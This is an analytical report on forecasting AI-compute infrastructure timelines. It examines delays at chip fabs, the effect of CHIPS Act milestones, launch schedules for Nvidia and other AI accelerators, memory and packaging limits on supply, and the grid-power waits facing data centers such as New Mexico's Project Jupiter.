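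The choice of baseline can hide a delay, as it did with Micron's New York fab. In 2024 Micron expected the fab to contribute to output in 2028. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware (2025) compared the project's environmental report with dates Micron had given in mid-2025 and concluded that there was no delay.

### Fabs that waited for customers

Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later, according to Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025). The company later moved the opening to the end of 2026, according to Construction Dive, or to 2027, according to ENR. The first date may refer to finishing the building and the second to starting production. Intel moved the start of operations to 2030 or 2031 in its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (February 2025). It said it would build more slowly but could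 speed up "if customer demand warrants".

Intel's spending fits that explanation. By the end of 2025, the company had put a little over $5 billion, or about 18%, into a $28 billion project, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). By VerWey's figures, that is roughly the cost of an unfinished shell with no equipment. County commissioner Tim Bubb told WYSU that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered the equipment, which he said takes about two years to arrive.

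A builder that waits for customers can't always catch up when they appear. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run short of capacity. *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that four months later workers in Ohio had installed a major roof truss, but the opening date was still 2030 or 2031. If Intel ordered the tools in January 2027 and Bubb is right about the lead time, they would arrive in early 2029. TSMC's Arizona fabs need 9 to 24 months from tool move-in to volume production. If Ohio takes as long, it would open between late 2029 and early 2031. Even with plenty of customers, Intel now has little room to bring its opening date forward.

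Samsung was in a better position in Taylor because its building was already mostly finished, much like TSMC's second Arizona fab. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025, and full production is due about 20 months later.

Weak demand also stopped two German projects. Intel announced its Magdeburg site in March 2022, postponed it for two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon-carbide power chips, shelved a planned fab in Saarland in October 2024, when sales of electric cars were growing more slowly than it had expected.

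Calling all of this a choice is somewhat generous to the companies. Intel and Samsung lacked customers partly because their processes had been late or had yielded poorly, and Intel was also short of money. Intel called the slower pace in Ohio "financially responsible", which leaves out that few outside companies wanted its chips.

### Fabs that waited for public money

Waiting for subsidies caused shorter delays. In June 2022 Intel postponed its Ohio groundbreaking ceremony because the CHIPS Act was stuck in Congress, then held it in September, after the law passed. TrendForce blamed the first postponement of Samsung's Taylor fab, from 2024 to 2025, on Samsung not having received its subsidy.

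But the longer delay at Taylor continued after the Commerce Department signed a $4.7 billion award with Samsung in December 2024. The fab still had no major customer or firm opening date until the Tesla contract seven months later. In Magdeburg, Intel cancelled its project even though the German government had offered about €10 billion, roughly a third of the planned investment. Public money can influence where a chipmaker builds, but in these two cases it couldn't make up for a lack of orders.

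### Fabs that builders couldn't finish sooner

Micron's first Idaho fab had a more ordinary delay, of 18 months. In September 2022 the company planned to start construction in early 2023 and make memory by 2025, according to AECCafe's *Micron Breaks Ground on Leading-Edge Manufacturing Fab in Boise, Idaho*. Micron started construction in October 2023. If "early 2023" meant by the end of March, the late start accounts for about seven months of the delay, and slower construction and equipping for the other eleven. The late start may have been partly deliberate, since memory prices had collapsed and Micron was cutting spending.

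Micron's delay in New York also combines a later start with a longer build. Its final environmental report moved the start of construction on the first fab from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the end from the second quarter of 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to CNYBJ. The start moved by 6 months and the end by 27, so 21 months of the delay came from a longer estimate of construction time. Micron said it had updated the dates based on the industry's experience with new American fabs, Construction Dive reported. This is reference-class forecasting, and the new plan of about 54 months is much more cautious than the old one of 33.

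Permitting had already delayed the New York project before that revision. When Micron announced it in 2022, site preparation was due in 2023. The company later moved this to 2024, after state and federal environmental reviews, and broke ground in January 2026. Micron also decided to open a second Idaho fab before the New York one, so part of New York's delay reflects a change of location. Idaho will make some of the memory planned for New York, and the second fab's first wafers are due in late 2028.

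Slow permits and construction delayed these fabs by about one and a half to two years. The five- to six-year delay in Ohio and the cancellation in Magdeburg both came mainly from a lack of customers. Forecasters should therefore treat demand as a separate risk, since adding a year for slow construction would have covered only a small part of the Ohio delay.

### Whether CHIPS Act milestones kept fabs on schedule

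The Commerce Department pays CHIPS Act grants in installments as a company reaches agreed construction and production milestones. A chipmaker that stops building receives no more money, which protects taxpayers and should give the company a reason to keep building.

This probably changed little. The department signed its contracts with Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Micron and Texas Instruments only in November and December 2024, more than two years after the law passed and after several of the delays. The grants were also small compared with the cost of building. Intel's award included up to $1.5 billion for Ohio, about 5% of the site's $28 billion cost, so avoiding an empty fab was worth far more to Intel than collecting the grant on time.

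The government also changed the terms when companies fell behind. It gave Micron about two more years to start its New York fabs, according to a news report copied into the forum thread *Development in and Around Syracuse Discussion*, and Tom's Hardware reported that some of the company's grant money would move to Idaho. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, and Intel said the new terms removed its earlier project milestones. The milestones in these contracts are therefore not firm deadlines.

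The tax credit may have had a stronger effect than the grants on when builders started. It now covers 35% of a qualifying investment, much more than the grants do, and the law as passed in 2022 requires construction to begin by the end of 2026. That gives companies a reason to break ground this year even if they are in no hurry to open. TSMC, for example, broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4 without a production date.

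### Which of these delays matter for AI compute

Micron's 18-month delay in Idaho probably matters more for AI compute in 2027 than Intel's much longer delay in Ohio. The Idaho fabs are part of Micron's plan to make more high-bandwidth memory, according to Micron's *U.S. expansion*. Memory was one of the main limits on accelerator production in 2026. An Idaho fab that opened in 2025 could have been ramping up during that shortage, although customers would have had to qualify its memory before using it. Intel had no large outside customer for AI accelerators in Ohio, so the delay there removed little expected AI compute.

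Taylor falls in between. Its first output, Tesla's AI5, is a chip for self-driving systems, so it will add little to data centers. Nam mentions reports that Samsung might make custom AI chips for Anthropic, which could make Taylor more important later. Kumamoto's first fab and the Sherman fab make chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. Servers need some analog chips too, but a compute forecast can ignore both sites.

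### Checking a new date, with Micron's New York fab as an example

These checks follow the order in which problems usually stop a fab:

1. Find out whether the builder has its permits and has started on the foundations.
2. Check whether it has ordered the tools, and count forward from their delivery.
3. Look for a named customer with a signed contract.
4. Check that the builder can pay for the fab even if public money comes late.
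5. Compare the planned duration with the builder's last fab in the same country.

Micron plans to produce its first wafer in New York in 2030, according to a company slide from May in *Micron NY Update* (Nehme, 2026). *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) gave the same year in December. Micron therefore meets its date if it produces a first wafer there by 31 December 2030.

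The permits no longer look like a serious risk. A county agency approved the final environmental report in November 2025, and Micron poured the first concrete in July, more than a quarter ahead of plan (Micron, 2026). The early start is mildly encouraging, but Micron hasn't set an earlier opening date.

It is too soon to learn much from tool orders. Equipment takes two years to arrive and about a year to install, so Micron would need to order it by around the end of 2027. Postponing those orders in 2028 would be a much stronger warning than anything visible at the site today.

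The customer check works differently for memory, because Micron sells similar chips to many buyers and doesn't need one large customer like Tesla to fill the fab. Its opening date depends more on whether the memory shortage lasts. The memory market has a history of sharp booms and slumps, and a slump in 2029 could make Micron slow down just as it was installing equipment. The company has said it will adjust its supply plans to the market.

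Finance looks strong for now. Micron raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 and expects to spend about $20 billion on New York by the end of the decade. But profits from the current shortage are paying for much of this, so the finance and demand checks could fail together.

Micron's record in Idaho suggests that the date is realistic. If New York also takes 45 months, its first wafer would come in October 2029 counting from the groundbreaking, or in April 2030 counting from the first concrete, which leaves 8 to 14 months to spare. New York may well be slower, because Idaho is Micron's home and already had a large campus. The Idaho fab also hasn't yet met its own date.

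A reasonable estimate is a 75% chance that the New York fab produces its first wafer by the end of 2030. The largest risk is a memory slump. If the Idaho fab misses its mid-2027 date, the forecast for New York should move back by about as long as Idaho's delay. Customers will still have to qualify the memory after the first wafer, so a compute forecast shouldn't count on much of it reaching AI accelerators before 2031.

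## How to judge a launch date for an AI chip

Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Rubin accelerator was in full production. It shipped the first racks to paying customers that August. A launch has several milestones, and a company can meet its date for one while missing another by half a year.

### From finished design to working racks

At tape-out, the designer sends the finished design to the fab. The first chips come back a few months later for testing, and if they have a serious fault, the designer has to change the design and wait for another batch. Customers then get samples, which they use to adapt their software and servers. "Full production" roughly means that suppliers have started making the product for sale. The first production shipments come next, followed by the first racks doing real work at a customer. Large-scale availability, when anyone can rent the chips or train a big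 model on them, comes last.

| Milestone | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch event | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Nvidia announces "full production" | September 2022 | November 2024 | January 2026 |
| First production shipments | October 2022 | November 2024 to January 2025 | August 2026 |
| An early general rental offer | July 2023, Amazon | February 2025, CoreWeave | By November 2026, Oracle and Google |

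Nvidia announced full production of the H100 about a month before the first shipments, but for Rubin the gap was seven months. ServeTheHome (2026) pointed out in January that Rubin hardware wasn't shipping and that the production ramp wouldn't start until the second half of the year. On May 31 Nvidia (2026) announced that Rubin was "ramping into full production", with production shipments to begin in the fall. Nvidia had announced full production before, and the headline of GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* ended with the word "again". Forecasters can ignore the phrase "full production" and look for the date of the first production shipments.

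Nvidia's fiscal calendar can also cause confusion about launch dates. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025. Nvidia promised the H100 for "the third quarter" of 2022, and it arrived a month late by the ordinary calendar but on time by the fiscal one.

### Blackwell's two problems

When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, it said products would be available later that year. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and customers would have data centers running in the quarter ending in January.

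According to DatacenterDynamics, reports emerged in early August that "unexpected design flaws" would delay Blackwell by about three months. A Blackwell GPU joins two large dies in one package. SemiAnalysis traced the fault to this packaging, which could warp because its parts expand by different amounts when heated. Nvidia never gave that much detail. Huang said that the chip worked but had a low yield, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

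Nvidia fixed the flaw by changing a mask, according to a statement from its finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted by Fierce Sensors. Huang said in late August that the change was complete. By Epoch AI's 16-week estimate, a die made that week would have shipped in mid-December. That fits MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), which records that Nvidia had shipped 13,000 sample GPUs by late October, and CRN's *Nvidia*, which reported that product shipments would begin by January. Those product shipments were three to six months late by Huang's May schedule, but probably on time by the looser promise from March.

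The server racks then caused a separate delay. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 rack links 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. In November, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times because of overheating. Huang said the ramp was in great shape. The following May, the Financial Times reported that suppliers had also had to fix leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, and that rack shipments had begun only around the end of the first quarter.

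CoreWeave was renting out GB200 racks by early February 2025, days after the end of the quarter when Huang had expected working data centers. Large clusters took longer, and in July xAI said it had 30,000 GB200 GPUs in use for training. A month later SemiAnalysis reported that nobody had completed a frontier-scale training run on GB200 racks, because the software and reliability still needed work. A forecaster who counted Blackwell as training compute from the "full production" announcement would have been at least nine months too early.

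### Rubin at the end of 2026

In June 2024, Nvidia first promised Rubin for 2026, and it later narrowed this to the second half of the year. The chips were in TSMC's fab by August 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. All six chips in the system had come back from manufacturing by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026), and customers had samples in February. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dates the first paid rack shipments to August 2026, so Rubin met its date.

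Rubin's sales also met Nvidia's forecast. Kress had predicted that Rubin would bring in about 20% of data-center revenue in the quarter ending in October, or roughly $20 billion, and it brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. By mid-November, Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to Nvidia's statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

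Analysts cut their forecasts for Rubin shipments in 2026. In April, TrendForce lowered Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments for the year from 29% to 22% (*Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments*, 2026). In late November, the bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin GPUs by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, and moved some deliveries into early 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*). Nvidia calls the ramp the fastest in its history, which could be true even if shipments fall well short of what analysts expected. It gave no shipment count (Blackwood, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, 2026).

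Rubin probably avoided the GB200's problems partly because it changed less of the rack. Nvidia described Rubin's rack as the third generation of the same family. The H100 was easier still because it used a single main die and fitted into ordinary eight-GPU servers.

### How other launches compare

The table measures slips from the last day of the promised period to the first production shipments or general availability. Microsoft never published its target for Maia 200, so that row relies on press reports.

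| Chip | Promise made | Promised for | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | October 2022 | None by fiscal quarter |
| Nvidia Blackwell | May 2024 | By July 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
| Nvidia Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | August 2026 | None |
| AMD MI300X | June 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| AMD MI350 | June 2024 | 2025 | June 2025 | None |
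| Google Trillium TPU | May 2024 | Late 2024 | December 2024 | None |
| Google Ironwood TPU | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | None |
| Amazon Trainium2 | November 2023 | 2024 | December 2024 | None |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2025 | None |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Not public | 2025 | January 2026 | Under 1 month |
| Intel Rialto Bridge | May 2022 | Samples in mid-2023 | Cancelled in March 2023 | Never launched |
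| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | 2024 | Dropped as a product in January 2025 | Never launched |
| Tesla Dojo, first full cluster | September 2022 | Early 2023 | Team disbanded in August 2025 | Lost |

Companies kept eight of the 13 promises, a much better record than for new chip processes. But these are well-known chips, not a random sample, and companies made seven of those eight promises only about a year ahead or less. By then a designer often has working chips, so a date for a chip three years away deserves less trust.

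Google's TPU schedule looks especially steady, but outsiders may never find out about delays that happen before a TPU is announced. Google announces TPUs a few months before customers can rent them, and it designs the racks and runs the data centers itself. Amazon is similar, and its Trainium2 shows that a large deployment can take many months even after a chip launches on time. Amazon opened the chip to customers in December 2024, but its cluster of nearly 500,000 chips for Anthropic didn't start running until October 2025.

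AMD launched the MI350 around the middle of the year it had promised. The next generation, the MI450, is harder because AMD is moving from eight-GPU servers to full racks of 72, the same step that gave Nvidia trouble with the GB200. AMD and OpenAI have scheduled the first gigawatt of MI450 chips for the second half of 2026.

The length of the delay to Microsoft's Maia 200 depends heavily on the date it is measured from. In June 2025 The Information reported that mass production had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, because of late design changes and staff turnover. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that the chip was running in a data center in Iowa. That was less than a month after the end of 2025, but perhaps half a year later than Microsoft had planned.

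### Slips and lost generations

A delay of a quarter or two is very different from a cancellation. Intel announced Rialto Bridge as the successor to its Ponte Vecchio GPU, but in March 2023 it cancelled the chip, postponed Falcon Shores to 2025 and told customers to wait for that instead. In January 2025 it decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip and to work on a later design, so anyone who had planned around Intel's GPUs lost two generations in under two years.

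Tesla designed Dojo to train its self-driving software. Elon Musk called the second version "an evolutionary dead end" when he shut the project down in August 2025, but said in January 2026 that Tesla would restart work on a third version. Meanwhile, Tesla had bought tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. In 2022, Meta had similarly dropped its first in-house inference chip after a disappointing trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Meta later deployed other in-house chips, mostly to rank posts and ads.

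Blackwell was late, but buyers had already ordered more than Nvidia could make, so Nvidia had strong reason to fix it. Intel had less reason to finish Falcon Shores, which had few committed buyers, and Tesla and Meta had less reason to finish their own chips because they could buy a better one elsewhere. It's therefore best to estimate the chance of cancellation separately from the length of a delay. As a rough judgment, a company's own chip with no outside customers might have a 20% or 30% chance of cancellation, and Nvidia's next main product perhaps a few percent.

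### Why a punctual chip can still be scarce

The number of accelerators that a designer can ship depends on the scarcest part:

GPUs shipped = the least of (good dies ÷ dies per GPU, memory stacks ÷ stacks per GPU, packaging slots)

A Rubin GPU uses two large dies and eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose suppliers deliver 240,000 dies, 800,000 stacks and enough packaging capacity for 90,000 GPUs in a month. The dies would be enough for 120,000 GPUs and the memory for 100,000, but Nvidia could ship only 90,000 because of the packaging limit. Doubling the packaging capacity would add only 10,000 GPUs, because there would be no memory for more.

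The H100 launched on time, but a shortage of packaging capacity limited supply, and for much of 2023 buyers faced waits of up to a year. That September, TSMC's chairman said the company could meet only about 80% of demand for its CoWoS packaging.

Memory has been a bigger worry for Rubin. Nvidia raised the required speed of HBM4 in the third quarter of 2025, which forced all three suppliers to change their designs, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026). TrendForce expected mass production to begin around the end of March 2026. Nvidia disputed the delay and told Tom's Hardware that its suppliers were on track for production shipments in the second half of the year. Both could be right, since memory can run a few months behind its own schedule without delaying the GPU's launch.

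A month later, TrendForce (2026) warned that relying on a single HBM4 supplier could slow Rubin's ramp. Prices for ordinary memory had risen so much that suppliers had less reason to favor HBM. In November, Nomura was still blaming low HBM4 yields, along with scarce packaging and the difficulty of cooling denser racks.

HBM has its own packaging problems because each stack consists of very thin memory dies joined by fine vertical connections (TechInsights, *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout*, 2026). If 99% of layers bond correctly and one bad layer ruins the stack, 89% of 12-layer stacks work, compared with 92% of 8-layer stacks.

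A designer can also keep the date by changing the product. Nvidia had planned 12-layer memory stacks for Rubin Ultra, the next version, but began considering smaller ones in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. Wang (2026) reported in September that Nvidia was leaning toward eight layers, in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. The same supply of memory dies could then equip up to 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. A total in H100-equivalents would include the extra GPUs but would not reflect the smaller memory, which would make some large models run less efficiently.

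### What buyers do when a chip is late

When a chip is late, most buyers take more of the previous generation. When GB200 racks were late, OpenAI asked Microsoft for Hopper chips at a Phoenix site where Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwells, The Information reported. Buyers can also rent chips, but they compete with everyone else who is waiting. In November 2026 Kress said that customers were renewing Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, according to 信報財經新聞's *美股業績丨輝達臨時CEO:Vera Rubin實現爆發式開局*. Switching to another designer's chips takes longer, because engineers have to adapt and test their software.

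Substitution also shows up in Nomura's figures. Its forecast of 60,000 racks of 72 GPUs in 2026 must include Blackwell, because its 1.63 million Rubin GPUs would fill fewer than 23,000. The cut in Rubin GPUs is equivalent to about 5,400 racks, but Nomura lowered its total rack forecast by only 2,000. Blackwell racks probably make up much of the difference.

But replacing GPUs one for one doesn't replace their computing power. TrendForce's April revision gives enough detail to estimate the loss. It lowered the expected growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 26.8% to about 26%, and raised Blackwell's share from 61% to 71% while cutting Rubin's. The table sets 2025 shipments at 100 and uses peak 8-bit rates of about 2.5 H100-equivalents for a Blackwell GPU and 8.8 for a Rubin.

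| Family | GPUs, old forecast | GPUs, new forecast | Compute, old forecast | Compute, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 | 193.4 | 223.7 |
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 | 323.6 | 243.9 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 | 529.7 | 476.4 |

The number of GPUs falls by less than 1%, but their total computing power falls by 10%. Shipping fewer Rubins reduces computing power by 79.7 units, and shipping more Blackwells adds 30.3, which offsets 38% of that loss. Without the drop in Hopper shipments, which TrendForce blamed on uncertainty over exports to China, the net loss would be about 9%.

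This loss is from one year's shipments, so it is a smaller share of all installed compute, and much of it is temporary if the missing Rubins arrive in 2027. A site that is short of power loses more, because Rubin does roughly twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Blackwell. If the site were filled with Blackwells instead, it would have only about half the planned compute until its owner replaced them.

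The delay may also have been partly Nvidia's choice. In January TrendForce reported that strong demand for Blackwell was one reason Nvidia had revised Rubin's production schedule. A chipmaker has less reason to hurry a new chip if the old one sells out at a good price.

### Checks for a new launch date

1. Identify the milestone, preferably first production shipments, and convert fiscal quarters to calendar dates.
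2. Look for tape-out and customer samples. Rubin shipped about a year after its chips were in the fab and six months after samples.
3. List what is new in the package, memory and rack. A new rack can delay working clusters even when the chip is ready.
4. Find out whether the memory has passed the designer's tests, and how many suppliers have qualified.
5. Compare the current specification with the one first announced.
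6. Ask who has ordered the chip and whether those buyers could easily use another. If they could, allow for cancellation.
7. Add two to nine months from first shipments to general rental, and more for large training clusters.

Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia promised for the second half of 2027, does well on most of these. It builds on a GPU that is already shipping, and demand is strong. The weak points are its memory and Kyber, the much denser rack that Nvidia designed for it. In July 2026 Nvidia denied a report that Kyber was late, and suppliers in Taiwan thought a delay wouldn't change the chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later Huang said the roadmap was intact but didn't address the rumor that Kyber had slipped to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

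Nvidia has perhaps a 75% chance of shipping some Rubin Ultra GPUs to paying customers by the end of 2027, but only about a 35% chance of shipping Kyber racks in quantity by then. If customers don't have samples by mid-2027, both estimates should fall sharply. Even an on-time launch would add little compute before 2028, so a compute forecast for 2027 should rely mainly on Rubin and Blackwell.

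## How to judge when a data center will have power

A large data center can wait two to ten years for a grid connection, depending mostly on where it is. Many developers now build their own power plants to avoid the wait, but those plants need air permits and fuel, and getting either can take longer than planned. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is leasing to run computers for OpenAI, had completed buildings but no power for them in November 2026.

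### From request to energization

The names differ between utilities, but a large connection usually goes through six steps:

1. Request: the developer asks the utility for a number of megawatts at a site by a certain date.
2. Study: engineers add the new load to a model of the grid and work out which lines and substations it would overload.
3. Agreement: the two sides sign a contract that sets the capacity, the upgrades, the dates and who pays.
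4. Upgrades: the utility gets permits and land rights, orders equipment and builds.
5. Substation: the utility or the developer builds a substation at the site, with transformers that lower the voltage.
6. Energization: both sides test the equipment, and the utility switches on the power, often in stages.

Grid upgrades usually take the longest. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to permit and build a new transmission line at four to eight years, compared with one to two years for a large data center. A site beside a line with spare capacity can avoid most of that wait, so two sites served by the same utility can get power at very different times. An outsider can't tell whether a site has that spare capacity until the interconnection study is done.

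### How long the wait is

Song and colleagues compared the time from planning to connection in the main data-center regions.

| Region | Planning to connection | Operating capacity | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 years | 850 MW | 250 MW |
| Tokyo | 10 years | 1,200 MW | 1,705 MW |
| Frankfurt | 7 years | 800 MW | 1,228 MW |
| London | 7 years | 1,290 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Virginia | 7 years | 11,300 MW | 37,500 MW |
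| Atlanta | 5 years | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Singapore | 4 years | 1,000 MW | 237 MW |
| Sydney | 3 years | 750 MW | 1,102 MW |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Mumbai | 2 years | 750 MW | 998 MW |

These figures are rough. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to "as much as seven" as requests surged between 2022 and 2024. Qu and colleagues give five to seven years. Seven years is therefore probably the slow end for Virginia. Qu and colleagues also cite waits of more than a decade in the United Kingdom, longer than the London figure in the table.

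Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests to join its queue, according to Cleanview, and Song and colleagues list grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada that have paused new applications.

Equipment backlogs add to the delay. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) describes waits of several years for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and of four to seven years for new gas turbines, although the fastest delivery a manufacturer quoted was three years. Cleanview explains that the three main makers of combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind used in large power plants, lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s and decided not to expand much this time. A developer that orders a large turbine in December 2026 should expect it between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. For a site to run on such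 turbines in 2028, the developer must already have ordered them.

### Why queues overstate demand

In April 2026, the Texas queue held 410 gigawatts of large-load requests, with data centers accounting for over 87%. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who track individual projects, consider 311 gigawatts of those requests to be "phantom" demand. Even the remaining 99 gigawatts would more than double the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the US large-load queue at over a terawatt, up from half a terawatt in December 2025. National peak demand is only about 760 gigawatts, according to figures cited by Song and colleagues.

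Queues grow this long because applying costs little and a place in line can be valuable. A developer with one project can apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets the earliest date, and each utility counts the full request. Where utilities work on a first-come, first-served basis, developers also have a reason to apply before they have a tenant, financing or even land, and they have to apply earlier as the queue gets longer.

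Texas tried to discourage such applications with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must prove site control, pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and accept that the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency. Texas also now screens for duplicate applications and prioritizes projects that are ready to build, according to Song and colleagues.

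Speculative filings began to slow after that, but the 410-gigawatt count came ten months after the law was signed, so the law hadn't cleared the queue by then. The $100,000 fee is also tiny for any real project, at about 0.001% of the $9 billion to $11 billion that an empty one-gigawatt data center costs by Cleanview's figures. Requiring proof of site control probably deters more speculation, because buying or optioning land takes a substantial amount of money. A Texas request that has passed these tests is better evidence than an older one, but much weaker evidence than a signed agreement.

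### Ways around the queue

| Option | Time to power | Cost | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 4 years | Lowest of the off-grid options at most large sites | Turbine delivery, air permit, pipeline |
| Small gas turbines or engines | Faster, but waits are growing | Up to about twice as much per gigawatt of data center | Air permit, breakdowns |
| Fuel cells | Fast once the permit and gas are in place | Not public for the largest projects | Unproven at gigawatt scale |
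| Solar panels and batteries | About 2 years | About 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas | Long cloudy spells, land |
| Flexible grid connection | No wait for some upgrades | Lost computing time, or batteries | Power cuts when the grid is strained |

OpenAI and its partners have used on-site generation more than anyone else, with 6.8 gigawatts under way by Cleanview's count. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines. It applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt plant in 2024 and received the permit six days later. For another Texas site, Vantage Data Centers ordered more than 670 piston engines that can produce a total of 2.58 gigawatts.

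Data centers with their own gas plants are expensive. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with Cleanview's figure of $9 billion to $11 billion for an ordinary shell. They aren't always faster, either. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses grid power, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Crusoe's Abilene site had about a fifth as much. Amazon may have found a utility with spare capacity, so this comparison doesn't show that grid power is generally faster. Power and cooling failures also took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

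Solar power with batteries avoids both the gas pipeline and the wait for turbines. Newkirk and colleagues modeled a system that has to keep the computers running through the worst cloudy week, so its cost depends more on that week than on average sunshine. In their model, power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, although both sites get the same annual sunlight. The cheapest design distributes direct current across the whole campus, which requires some safety equipment that is not yet on the market.

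A flexible connection uses the grid's spare capacity. Utilities usually check whether they could serve a new load at full power during the year's highest peak, even though they have capacity to spare most of the time. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the American grid could take another 76 gigawatts if new users could cut their demand by 0.25% at the right times. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, plans to connect large loads this way without waiting for upgrades.

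AI training can tolerate some power cuts because a training run can pause and resume. Newkirk and colleagues found that raising a site's power availability from 90% to 99% of hours was almost always worth the money, but that paying for 99.9% was not worthwhile at any location. At 99% availability, a training site could be without power for up to 88 hours a year, so it could accept some cuts or use batteries to cover short ones. Sites that serve users directly are less able to tolerate cuts.

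### Project Jupiter: permits and a pipeline

Stack Infrastructure, owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, is building Project Jupiter near Santa Teresa, on the Mexican border. Oracle is the tenant. The campus is designed for 2.45 gigawatts and would make its own electricity from gas. The original public schedule had construction starting in the last quarter of 2025 and operations starting a year later.

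In November 2025 the project applied for permits for two separate gas-turbine plants, east and west. In New Mexico, as elsewhere in the United States, a plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a much longer review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The developers also hadn't secured the turbines, and wrote in one application that the models would depend "on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a hearing.

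Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so expected nitrogen oxide emissions fell from nearly 500 tons a year to about 37. But the site would still emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Local opposition continued. Bloom's fuel cells had previously powered mostly commercial sites of a few megawatts.

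Even after the switch, the gas supply still depended on a new pipeline about 18 miles long. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to have it working by August 15, 2026. In March the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern had 30 days to fix this and didn't, so in May FERC began a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. Transwestern swore that no workable alternative existed. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the state had refused the route twice and the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027.

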